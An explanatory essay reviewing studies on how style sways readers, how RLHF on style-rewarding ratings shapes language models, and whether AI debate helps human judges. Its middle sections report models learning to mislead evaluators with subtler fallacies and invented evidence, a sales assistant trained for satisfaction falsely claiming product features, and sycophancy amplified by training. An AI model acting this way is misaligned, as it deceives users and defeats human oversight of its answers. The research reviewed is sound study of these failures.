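At the bottom of that interval, experts would reject the machine's advice two times out of three. At the top, they would prefer it more strongly than laypeople did. The result is therefore compatible with experts strongly resisting the cues, being strongly swayed by them, or responding no differently from anyone else. The lack of a significant preference among experts doesn't show that they saw through the prose or that they found the two advisers equally good.

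The MBA students' figure looks more like resistance, but their interval overlaps with the laypeople's. In the study's larger second experiment, laypeople who didn't know the source chose the machine's advice only 53.7% of the time, close to both trained groups' figures.

The study also provides little evidence on whether experts can recognize machine text. Terwiesch and Meincke report that most of the MBA students and experts had guessed the purpose of the study by the end. Participants said they could not tell whose advice was whose, but the researchers did not test this. The researchers also asked which advice was more useful, and advice can be useful even if its reasoning is poor. The published study acknowledges that participants judged substance and delivery together.

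### Philosophers' verdicts on familiar cases

Experiments on philosophers have had much larger samples, but their participants judged cases instead of rating arguments. Schwitzgebel and Cushman, in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), compared 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy to 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects.

Everyone rated two versions of the runaway-boxcar dilemma described earlier, known as the trolley problem. In the switch case, someone diverts the boxcar towards one person. In the other case, someone puts a person in its path, either by pushing them or by dropping them through a trapdoor. Of the people who read the switch case first, 24% rated it the same as pushing, compared with 45% of those who read the pushing case first. The main analysis found that the order affected philosophers no less than other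 people, and it had a good chance of detecting even a small difference. Another analysis suggested a smaller effect for philosophers, but the difference was not significant (p = .08).

Wording had a larger effect. In one scenario, a disease was expected to kill 800 people. One programme would save 200 of them for certain, while the other had a one-in-four chance of saving everyone and a three-in-four chance of saving nobody. The table shows how many people chose the gamble in scenarios like this when the options were described in terms of lives saved and when they were described in terms of deaths.

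| Readers | "Saved" wording | "Die" wording |
|---|---|---|
| Philosophers | 32% | 79% |
| Other academics | 43% | 83% |

The two wordings describe the same outcomes, so the effect comes almost entirely from a surface feature. Philosophers showed it as strongly as anyone else.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested whether reflection or specializing in ethics would reduce the effects of order and wording. Half of the participants had to wait 15 seconds before answering and were told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case. They took about twice as long, but order and wording affected them just as much. Ethics specialists did no better than other philosophers. When the switch case came first, 26% of the specialists rated the two trolley cases alike, compared with 56% when it came second. For the other philosophers, the figures were 42% and 52%.

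The order of cases may affect philosophers' principles less than their verdicts. The doctrine of double effect holds that using someone's death as a means is worse than causing it as a side effect. In a 2012 study, Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that the share of philosophers who accepted this doctrine differed by 16 percentage points between the two orders. In the 2015 study, the difference was three points, which was not statistically significant.

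### Is this a fair test of expertise?

Defenders of philosophical expertise can question whether the effects are mistakes. Mandel argues that people may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", and "400 people will die" as "at least 400". On that reading, it can be rational to prefer the safe option under the first wording and the gamble under the second. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that, if so, people should respond to each wording the same way every time. But participants' choices moved towards an even split after they had seen a similar problem with the opposite wording.

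In *How not to test for philosophical expertise*, Rini objects that philosophers already know the trolley cases and most other people do not, so the two groups are doing different tasks. Rini also distinguishes having better intuitions from making better use of them. A philosopher's immediate reactions may be as unreliable as anyone's, but a careful philosopher can discard hesitant or unstable ones before building a theory on the rest.

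The 2015 experiment partly answers this, because philosophers who said they had a stable opinion about the trolley problem showed order effects at least as large as other philosophers did. But people can be wrong about how stable their opinions are, and rating a case in an online survey is different from developing a theory.

Rini's distinction matters for moral arguments because readers evaluating one can do more than react to a case. They can compare a premise with their other beliefs, look for counterexamples, and check whether the conclusion follows. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite a 1991 study by Kuhn in which philosophy graduate students evaluated arguments and evidence substantially better than comparison groups that included schoolteachers. This is some evidence that philosophers find more errors, although people who are already good at evaluating arguments may be more likely to study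 philosophy.

In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, Horvath and Wiegmann tested whether moral philosophers resist five framing effects better than laypeople. In one scenario, a man can lure a shark away from five swimmers, but it will kill a fisherman on the way. Participants read a description of the outcome that said either that the swimmers would be saved or that the fisherman would be killed, and then said whether the man should do it. The wording significantly affected laypeople but not moral philosophers. However, the wording of a problem similar to the disease problem did significantly affect philosophers.

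Across all five scenarios, the effect was smaller for philosophers, but not significantly so. In the discussion below their post, the researchers accept that the shark result would not be significant after correcting for multiple tests. They think philosophers have an advantage in some cases, but that only experiments can show which ones.

### Judges and facts they should ignore

Judges have to set irrelevant information aside as part of their job, but *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?* (Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski, 2005) found that they often struggle to do so. Information such as an alleged rape victim's sexual history influenced their decisions even when they had been reminded that it was inadmissible or had ruled so themselves. They did better on some tasks, such as ignoring what a search had found when deciding whether there had been probable cause for it.

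In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (2016), Spamann and Klöhn gave US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal from an international tribunal. Legally irrelevant facts about the defendant affected their decisions, but a weak precedent had no detectable effect. The judges' written reasons discussed the precedent and did not mention these facts about the defendant.

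Both studies changed the facts that judges knew but not the prose, and a judge who is swayed by a sympathetic defendant might still be indifferent to an elegant brief. But the judges' written reasons suggest that studies of style should be cautious about experts' explanations, which may leave out something that influenced the verdict.

### Discounting a cue without finding the error

The best evidence that expertise can help comes from experiments on scientific explanations. In 2008, Weisberg and colleagues asked people to rate explanations of psychological findings. One was that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble imagining the point of view of someone who knows less. The bad one only restated the finding. Some versions also included the claim that brain scans linked the effect to circuits in the frontal lobe, which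 did nothing to explain it.

Adding irrelevant neuroscience to bad explanations raised the ratings they received from 81 novices and 22 neuroscience students, but not from 48 neuroscience experts. Adding it to good explanations lowered the experts' ratings.

An irrelevant sentence about the brain adds a claim, so it is not purely a surface feature. It is like adding the date France abolished the death penalty to an argument that executions are wrong. It also makes the text longer, but length does not fully explain its appeal. Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015), in *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, found that length and neuroscience each independently made explanations more satisfying.

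Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024), in *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect*, repeated the test with 430 people, ranging from those without a high school diploma to neuroscience professors. Their results make it possible to separate two quantities:

Effect of the neuroscience = average rating with it − average rating without it

Discrimination = average rating of good explanations − average rating of bad ones

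The irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings from less expert readers, and this effect fell as expertise rose. But readers with more expertise were not significantly better at telling good explanations from bad ones. On a scale from −3 to 3, good explanations averaged 0.89 and bad ones 0.20, and some experts with years in academia gave a 2 or 3 to an explanation that was only a restatement.

Other experts have done better. In *Does expertise moderate the seductive allure of reductive explanations?* (2019), Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor recruited 580 people with graduate training in six sciences and philosophy. According to Väth and colleagues, experts in that study rated good explanations 1.53 on average and bad ones −0.66, a gap about three times as large. Väth and colleagues also found that ratings varied widely between explanations, so the choice of examples may affect how well experts seem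 to do.

A cue can also make good reasoning look worse. For more than a decade, one of Väth's colleagues had used the explanation about other people's knowledge in a class for biology and biochemistry students. Among 887 students, the good explanation averaged 0.83 without the neuroscience and 0.28 with it, on a scale from −2 to 2. The bad explanation averaged −0.04 without it and 0.07 with it. Adding the neuroscience cut the gap between good and bad from 0.87 to 0.21, mostly because students rated the good explanation lower. This was a single example, and the larger online experiment found no significant pattern of this kind.

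It is also unclear how much influence experts have to resist. A meta-analysis of 60 experiments found that neuroscience had only a mild effect on laypeople, and that it affected their satisfaction with an explanation more than their jury verdicts. In *Does Reductive Information Increase Satisfaction With Scientific Explanations?*, Wilson, Lonergan and colleagues (2025) ran three preregistered experiments on a related effect, in which irrelevant jargon from a more basic science makes an explanation seem better, such as chemistry jargon in a biology explanation. None replicated the effect. Wilson and colleagues suggest that it may be weaker than researchers had thought and may be changing over time.

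### When experts dislike machine prose

Expert readers sometimes reject machine writing outright, but this can depend on the model's training. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked graduates of top creative writing programmes and three 2024 models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of well-known authors. Then 28 readers with the same training as the graduates and 516 college-educated general readers compared human and machine passages without knowing which was which.

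At first, the models worked only from instructions and examples. The researchers then fine-tuned ChatGPT (trained it further) on the complete works of each of 30 authors. The table shows how often readers chose the machine's passage. The paper gives the percentages for the fine-tuned model, and those for the prompted models are calculated from its odds ratios.

| Question | Readers | Prompted models | Fine-tuned model |
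|---|---|---|---|
| Better writing | Trained writers | 27% | 58% |
| | General readers | 57% | 70% |
| Closer to the author's style | Trained writers | 29% | 74% |
| | General readers | 51% | 80% |

The trained writers strongly preferred human passages to those from prompted models, but they preferred the machine's passages once the models were fine-tuned. They were still less enthusiastic than general readers, so their training made some difference. They had evidently resisted the way the models wrote when prompted, and this resistance did not extend to a model trained to write differently. Fine-tuning and generating the text cost a median of $81 per author.

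Before the model was fine-tuned, the more confidently a software detector labelled a passage as machine-written, the less likely trained writers were to choose it. This link was much weaker among general readers. Clichés and other measured style features explained about 16% of the link among trained writers. After fine-tuning, the detector flagged only 3% of the machine's passages, down from 97%, and the features no longer explained a significant share. The researchers measured detectability with software and did not ask readers to guess who had written each passage, so the study does not show that trained writers recognized the machine's writing.

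These results may not carry over to moral arguments. The trained readers had written the human passages, and although nobody judged their own, they may have shared a taste for a certain kind of prose. More importantly, style is a large part of what makes fiction good, so a trained writer is right to pay attention to it. Someone judging an argument's reasoning has to set style aside, and a literary education may not teach that. It could even make a reader more sensitive to bad prose in a sound argument.

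### Does recognizing the machine help?

People who use language models a lot can become very good at recognizing machine-written text. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors of AI-generated text* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025) reports an experiment in which people sorted 300 non-fiction articles into human and machine writing. The majority vote of five frequent users, who had received no special training for the task, was wrong about only one article.

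In the Wharton study, people chose the machine's advice about seven percentage points less often when they knew its source. A reader who correctly recognized machine text might show a similar drop in preference for it.

But that is a reaction to the source of the argument. Someone who marks down every machine-written argument will mark down the sound ones too, and will be no better at telling which of two arguments by the same model is better.

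### Training people to read arguments

Teaching people logic does not reliably make them better at using it. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite a study in which a 40-hour lecture course in formal logic did not improve undergraduates' performance on the Wason selection task, a reasoning puzzle about testing a rule.

Studying philosophy may change people's judgments without giving them a general skill. Daily Nous' *Does Studying Philosophy Develop Special Skills That Improve One's Intuitions?* describes a study at the University of Warsaw that followed philosophy undergraduates and other students for three and a half years. The researchers concluded that philosophy students judge well-known thought experiments differently from others because they have learned the standard interpretations.

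Knowing the standard objections on a topic could still help someone judge a moral argument about it. A reader who has studied the death penalty will notice if an argument against it ignores the objection that murderers forfeit their right to life. The same reader may judge an argument on an unfamiliar topic no better than anyone else.

Väth and colleagues recommend teaching students to tell real explanations from empty ones. Their classroom exercise ended by showing students how the irrelevant neuroscience had affected the ratings, but they did not test whether students judged later explanations better. Schwitzgebel and Cushman suggest that training with feedback may work better than general education in logic. Such practice seems most likely to help people find invalid steps, false statistics and contradictions, because teachers can easily give feedback on those errors. Feedback on a disputed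 moral premise is harder to give, since the teacher may be the one who is wrong.

No published experiment seems to have trained people in this way and then tested them on polished, machine-written moral arguments. A study could give trained and untrained readers sound and flawed arguments written by people and by machines, each in a plain and a polished version. The readers would guess who wrote each argument, rate its reasoning, and mark any errors.

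Readers' guesses would measure recognition, and the difference between their ratings of the plain and polished versions would measure how far they discount style. To measure error-finding, the researchers would count how many planted flaws readers found and how often they reported flaws in sound arguments. The false reports matter because training could simply make readers more suspicious, and a reader who objects to everything will find every planted flaw.

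## What happens when models are trained on ratings that reward style?

Training a model on ratings that reward style makes that style more common without necessarily improving the reasoning. Experiments on small models show this fairly clearly, including one in which a model learned to write moral arguments. The extent of the effect in the largest commercial models is less clear, partly because the best-known experiment with human evaluators had serious design problems.

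### From ratings to training

Developers often train language models on people's preferences, using a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It has three steps:

1. People compare two answers to the same request and choose the better one.
2. A second model, called a reward model, learns to predict their choices by giving each answer a score, or reward.
3. The language model writes many answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A penalty stops the model from drifting too far from its starting point.

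The reward model usually relies on the same Bradley-Terry formula as the chatbot rankings, except that the scores belong to answers instead of chatbots:

logit P(A beats B) = reward of A − reward of B

If raters choose the polished version of the death-penalty argument over the plain one 60% of the time, the polished version's reward will be higher by ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41. This formula doesn't adjust for style, as rankings can, so a preference for polish raises the reward just as a preference for a better answer would.

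The third step can then enlarge the preference. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealized version of this training. Applied to the example, it gives:

odds of writing the polished version = odds before training × e^(β × 0.41)

Here β measures how strongly the training favors high rewards. If raters prefer the polished version six times out of ten, a model that originally wrote each version half the time would write the polished one 60% of the time if β is 1, 88% if β is 5, and 98% if β is 10. Real training only approximates this formula.

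Shapira and colleagues prove that, under gentle training, any feature becomes more common if answers with that feature get higher rewards on average. Under stronger training, a few answers with extremely high rewards can reverse this effect. The result also applies to length and layout, but they tested only sycophancy. They used factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, and had public reward models score 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, agreement got the higher average reward. Choosing the highest-scoring of several replies made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the others, as the theory predicts.

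### Wrong answers that became more convincing

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) was the first paper to report clearly, with human evaluators, that this kind of training can make answers more convincing without making them more correct. The study used two tasks with known right answers. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, had three minutes with the passage to decide which answer was right. In the other, a model wrote a computer program, and ten students had ten minutes to decide whether it worked.

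For the questions about passages, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of arguments about such passages and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. For programs, the reward depended on passing the two easiest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests.

| Task and reward | Rise in evaluators' approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers that evaluators approved, before and after |
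|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, judgments of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Passages, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models' answers were hardly more correct after training than before. The evaluators were not making less effort either, since they used the full three minutes on passages both times and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

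Training changed more than the model's style. Before training, the model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. Afterwards, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, its fallacies were subtler and its invented evidence was more believable. Consistency normally counts in an argument's favour, so evaluators had a reason to reward it.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, later inspected the code and found that training had cut the models' passages so short that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward model never saw the passages, so it could not reward correct answers, only arguments that sounded right.

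Chandna and colleagues then reran the version based on Chatbot Arena votes, with a newer model and the full passages. This time, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they removed the restored text but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human evaluations or rerun the other two versions. The programming task had a milder form of the same flaw, with about a third of the problem descriptions cut off.

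Wen and colleagues replied that they limited the information by design, because real evaluators can't check everything either. But their paper had not mentioned this limit, which makes the experiment a poor guide to how often ordinary training has this effect. The evaluators still approved more of the wrong answers, but after the re-analysis, the likely cause is that the training rewarded persuasive arguments and gave the model little chance to be right.

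That may be usual for moral arguments, because nobody can look up whether a disputed moral premise is right. A reward model that cannot distinguish defensible premises from indefensible ones has to score an argument by how it sounds, much as Wen's reward models did.

Training a model to satisfy users can increase its false claims even when it has the correct information. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied shopping assistants that had product data customers could not see. They compared a small Llama 3 model before and after training for customers' immediate satisfaction. When the data showed that a product lacked a feature the customer wanted, the model claimed that the product had it 11.8% of the time before training and 67.9% after. When the data left the question open, such claims rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. The model's internal probabilities suggested that training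 had mostly changed what it told customers, not what information it had.

### Where reward models and people disagree

Reward models don't simply copy raters' tastes. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared people's judgments with those of four reward models on pairs of answers meant to differ in only one respect. A language model rewrote answers to make them longer, more like a list, heavier in jargon, more sycophantic or vaguer. In one pair, a plain sentence about blood pressure became a sentence about "hemodynamic homeostasis". For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs.

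On average, people slightly disfavoured these features (r = −.12), while the reward models favoured them (r = .36). For jargon and vagueness, the reward models' choices differed from those of most human judges on more than half the pairs. The models matched people most closely on structure, because both had about the same preference for lists.

The data used to train these reward models may explain the difference. When only one of two answers contained jargon, raters chose that answer 54.4% of the time, and when only one had list formatting, they chose it 65.5% of the time. But people did not favour jargon when the researchers isolated its effect. Perhaps better answers in the original data happened to contain more technical terms, and the reward models learned to reward the terms themselves.

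Replacing a specific claim with a general one removes content, so vagueness is not purely a surface feature. A reward model that gives a higher score to the vague version is making a worse error than one that gives a higher score to a list. The questions in this study were mostly general or scientific, and people's preferences may differ when they judge moral arguments.

*Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found a consistent but modest preference for longer answers in raw preference data, and only limited individual effects of length, sentiment and politeness. Even a small preference in the data can have a large effect on the model, because training repeatedly pushes the model towards whatever the reward model scores highly.

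Reward models have also changed as developers have tried to correct them. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, most of them among the best available, on school maths problems. It paired a wrong answer with a correct one that was either concise (171 words on average) or wordy (477). An older model gave the wordy answers higher scores. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the data to remove that bias, gave them lower scores and more often rated a concise wrong answer above a wordy correct one.

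All five reward models still penalized uncertainty. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to an answer lowered its reward, even when the answer was wrong. When the correct answer was the hedged one, the models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. The earlier experiment on assertive answers found that human raters share this preference. If it carries over to moral arguments, training will favour "you must keep your promise" over "you should probably keep your promise", regardless of which one the reasons support.

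### Rewarding a model for its moral arguments

In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (October 2026), the small model Gemma-4 4B learned to write moral arguments by judging its own. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues took dilemmas from four classic works of literature and kept the 156 in which a logic program confirmed that no action could satisfy both conflicting duties. The model argued each dilemma from five assigned ethical frameworks, including utilitarianism and Kantian ethics.

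For each task, the model wrote eight answers and compared every pair in both orders. If its preference changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie. An answer that won more comparisons earned a higher reward, minus a penalty for being longer than the other seven.

No human took part in this training, and although the judge agreed with people fairly well overall, it did so mainly on clear cases. On 15,000 pairs of short human-written arguments, it agreed with people 93% of the time when they strongly preferred one argument, but only 55% of the time, close to chance, when they barely preferred one. It also left a third of the pairs undecided. The arguments in this check were much shorter than the trained model's answers.

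Between its first and second pass through the dilemmas, the model's use of words such as "must" and "should" rose by one standard deviation, or by about a quarter of one after accounting for longer answers. Its sentences became shorter, and it replaced headings and numbered lists with bullet points and bold text. It also used "because", "though" and "even if" less often.

In an early answer about state execution, the model wrote that people have unconditional worth *because* they are rational agents. In a late answer to the same dilemma, it wrote that we *must* move beyond sentimentality and examine Kant's principle directly. These are single sentences from long answers, so they illustrate the change in style but don't prove that the later argument had fewer reasons.

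"Must" and "should" were rewarded more than any other feature the researchers measured. Features that were rewarded more also tended to increase more (ρ = .61), which is good evidence that training on the reward produced the style. But "must" can also make a claim stronger, so the change was not entirely superficial.

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues then tested the model on moral questions it had not trained on.

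| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options are reversed (ambiguous dilemmas) | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Advice is indirect | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Model sides with whoever tells the story (sycophancy) | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Model accepts the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Model picks the accepted moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The trained model gave firmer and steadier verdicts, but the measures closest to good judgment did not improve. It was no less likely to side with whoever told the story, and slightly more likely to accept a user's framing of a problem. Its performance on fables fell by a small but statistically clear amount (95% interval 1.5 to 4.8 points). Someone who tested the model only by reversing the options would have concluded that its moral judgment had improved.

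The model's verdicts became steadier after training, but its preferences between human-written arguments became less consistent. Its preference changed with the order of the arguments in 38.5% of pairs, up from 29.9% before training.

The same pattern appeared in two variations of the training, one with invented dilemmas and one that also trained the model's private reasoning before each answer. But the researchers ran each version only once, on one small model. They also never trained a model against a separate judge, so the pattern may be partly due to the model judging its own answers. Choosing the moral of a fable is a different skill from weighing two duties, so a lower score on fables doesn't show that the model's arguments about dilemmas got worse.

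The answers grew from 780 words to 1,078 despite the length penalty, because the penalty compared each answer only with the seven others written for the same task. If all eight grew together, none lost any reward. The judge favoured longer answers, but the penalty roughly cancelled that preference within each group, so the researchers think the growth was a by-product of the new style.

### Correcting the reward

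A length penalty that does shorten answers can cause other problems. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small Llama model with no length penalty, a moderate one or a strong one. The strong penalty cut answers to 170 tokens, from 204 with no penalty. But it also raised the model's stated confidence from 0.80 to 0.84 and lowered its accuracy on open-ended factual questions from 56% to 41%. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed where they had been before training.

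This is probably because hedges take up space. A model pushed toward shorter answers can drop them, and reward models give the resulting confident answers high scores.

Lamparth and colleagues prove that developers cannot rule out such side effects by testing a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers, even if they know the true quality of each answer. The trained model may write quite different answers, and the side effects appear only in those. They recommend examining what the trained model writes and tracking at least its length, confidence and sycophancy. They surveyed 30 published remedies and found none with enough reported evidence to show that it had removed a bias instead of moving it. Developers who follow the recommendation could still miss changes in features they don't measure.

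Another remedy is to train the reward model not to reward style. Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs in which the worse answer had extra jargon, vagueness or another unwanted feature. The reward models' disagreement with people fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length. It rose slightly for structure and sycophancy, where the models had been no more biased than people before the training. Because the method uses people's choices as the standard, it can't correct a bias that people share, such as a liking for lists that add nothing.

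Fein and colleagues instead edited the reward model's internal activity. They found the average difference between its activity on hedged and direct answers, and subtracted that component before the model calculated the reward. This reduced the biases about length, uncertainty and the position of an answer. It did not work well for sycophancy or for a preference for particular models' writing styles. These two biases seem to involve more than one simple component. The failure on writing style matters here because a model's characteristic style is much of what readers respond to when they compare machine and human prose.

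Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest penalty on agreement that would stop training from increasing sycophancy. They have not tested the penalty in training, and it depends on a program that can reliably detect when an answer endorses a user's false belief. In a moral dispute, someone would first have to decide which beliefs are false.

They also see their results as a reason to consider replacing human raters with explicit rules or other models. The evidence on model raters is not encouraging. In Bharadwaj's tests, the three commercial models used as judges preferred the sycophantic answer about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. The self-judging Gemma model was trained without human ratings, but its style still became more emphatic and its moral judgment did not improve.

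The largest improvement came from showing the reward models the whole passage, which gave them the information they needed and raised accuracy by 23 points in Chandna's rerun. Developers could similarly give raters evidence about a moral argument's factual premises, but they could not do this for its disputed moral premises.

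## Can a person judge fairly between two machine advocates?

People usually judge better after hearing two opposed advocates than after hearing one, at least on questions with known answers. No experiment has shown the same for moral disputes. The person judging can also remove the advantage that better prose gives one side, but equal polish doesn't by itself make it easier to see which case is sound.

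### Hearing only one side

A one-sided case argues for an assigned conclusion, whether or not the balance of reasons supports it. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when people repeatedly hear one moral outlook. They set up two versions of GPT-4o, one that reasoned as a deontologist, judging acts by whether they follow moral rules, and one that reasoned as a utilitarian, judging acts by their effect on overall well-being.

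In the first experiment, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with one of the two versions, assigned at random, and judged it again. Two weeks after that, they judged all 20 alone once more.

In ten of the dilemmas, harming someone would bring about a greater good, so the two outlooks conflict. In the other ten, the benefit was too small to justify the harm on either outlook. Comparing the two sets gives each person separate utilitarian (U) and deontological (D) scores. The standard formulas are:

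U = share of harms rejected when the benefit is small − share rejected when it is large

D = share of harms rejected when the benefit is large / (1 − U)

Someone who rejects 90% of the harms with small benefits and 50% of those with large ones has a U of 0.4 and a D of about 0.83. Because the scores are separate, a conversation can raise one without lowering the other, as happened in this experiment. The table shows, in standard deviations, how far each group outscored the other on the score that its version of the model favoured.

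| Score | Group ahead | Right after the conversations | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological | Deontological version | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| Utilitarian | Utilitarian version | 0.98 | 0.73 |

These are large effects, and more than half of each remained after two weeks. Lyu and colleagues conclude that people had internalized the arguments. That may be right, but people judged the same 20 dilemmas each time and could have remembered some of their earlier answers. The experiment also can't separate style from reasoning, because both versions gave reasons.

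Chance determined which outlook gained strength. This is worrying for an adjudicator, because someone who had talked to the other version would probably have judged some of the same dilemmas differently.

A second experiment, with 274 Americans, included a group that didn't talk to an AI. Compared with that group, people who had talked to the deontological version scored 0.77 standard deviations higher on deontology and 0.75 lower on utilitarianism. The utilitarian version raised utilitarian scores by 0.67.

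Everyone then rated 11 proposed policies, including legal euthanasia, compulsory organ donation and restrictions on guns. Although the model's task had been to discuss the dilemmas, not these policies, the rise in deontological scores predicted lower support for ten of the policies and less willingness to vote for each of the 11. The rise in utilitarian scores predicted neither. This part of the evidence is weaker because the researchers randomly assigned the conversations but not the scores, so something else about high scorers may explain their views on policy.

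### Arguing back less with a machine

People may be easier to persuade when they think they are talking to an AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. Some thought they were talking to another participant, others to a chatbot. In fact, a language model wrote all the replies, with instructions to argue against the participant's view.

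Participants who thought they faced an AI disagreed less openly, used fewer words such as "but" and "however", and gave fewer reasons for their own position. They also changed their minds more. Tomaino thinks people see little point in arguing with something they can't persuade. Arguing back makes people come up with reasons for their own view, which strengthens it, so those who don't argue are easier to persuade.

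The experiments support this explanation. Participants argued more, and the AI's advantage shrank, when the researchers told them that the AI could be persuaded or gave them the goal of persuading it. The advantage disappeared when participants received a message they couldn't answer.

That last result may explain why Krügel's and Landes's participants, who read fixed advice, were not significantly more influenced by it when they thought a machine had written it. It also suggests that this effect is a smaller risk for adjudicators who read written cases than for those who chat with the advocates. But the opinions tested were everyday ones, and people may argue harder over moral convictions.

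Reason describes an earlier experiment with a similar result. Participants debated either GPT-4 or another person, and their views moved further towards their opponent's when they believed the opponent was an AI. The researchers suspected that people mind losing to a machine less. But participants judged for themselves whether their opponent was an AI, so a convincing opponent may simply have seemed more like one.

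An AI also doesn't need to be labeled as an AI to persuade people. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* reports a preregistered experiment with 955 people, in which conversations with an AI reduced these beliefs even when participants thought they were talking to a human.

Arguing back protects a person's existing view whether or not it is right, so telling adjudicators to argue back would make them more stubborn but no fairer. A second advocate can argue back instead, which leaves the adjudicator free to listen to both.

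### Why a second advocate might help

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes using debate to train AI systems on questions too hard for a human to check alone. Two systems each give an answer and then take turns making short statements. A human judge picks the system that gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

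"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on holiday. One system suggests Alaska and the other suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. The first then points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to compare everything about the two places, because the systems keep focusing on the point that decides the question.

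The debate proposal assumes that it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show where this holds. A judge may reject a good refutation after already believing the lie, or may not understand the subject well enough to follow it. Irving and colleagues also note that someone could easily believe debate works for identifying a cat in a hidden photograph but doubt that it works for complex moral questions.

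In the original proposal, each system also chooses its own answer, and both may choose the same one. Here, each advocate is assigned a conclusion, so an advocate whose conclusion is wrong can win only by misleading the judge.

### Debates with known answers

Most experiments compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single advocate argues for one of two answers and is right half the time. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used questions about science fiction stories that the judges couldn't read. The advocates could read the stories and show the judges short, software-verified quotations. Judges did better with two advocates than with one when the advocates were people, mostly experienced debaters, but not when they were copies of GPT-4. GPT-4 was poor at using evidence from the stories and at answering its opponent.

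Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got better results from machine advocates on the same kind of question. They had GPT-4 Turbo write 16 versions of each argument and used the one that another model judged most persuasive. The human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without help. In tests with machine judges, making advocates more persuasive led to more correct verdicts when two debated but fewer when one argued alone, so a skilled opponent seems to make persuasiveness less dangerous.

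Those judges had no opinion about the stories beforehand. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested whether debate helps people who already have opinions, using 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. Participants judged factual claims about COVID-19 after hearing either one copy of GPT-4o or a debate between two. Debate clearly helped people with mainstream views, who were right 71.1% of the time after a debate and 55.9% after hearing one advocate. Among sceptics, the figures were 69.0% and 64.3%, which is not a significant difference.

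The newest of these experiments used a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people questions about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as whether supersonic airliners had ever been in commercial use. The table gives judges' final accuracy in all four studies.

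| Study | Advocates | One advocate | Two advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | 74% | 84% |
| | GPT-4 | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | GPT-4o | 60.0% | 70.1% |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | 48.8% | 57.6% |

The advantage of about ten points is fairly consistent, but the last row is weaker evidence than it seems. Judges who saw a debate showed a statistically significant improvement from 41.3%, but the percentages imply only about 92 judges, and 53 right answers out of 92 is not clearly better than guessing. Because the group began below 50%, some of its improvement may have come from people who were guessing both times.

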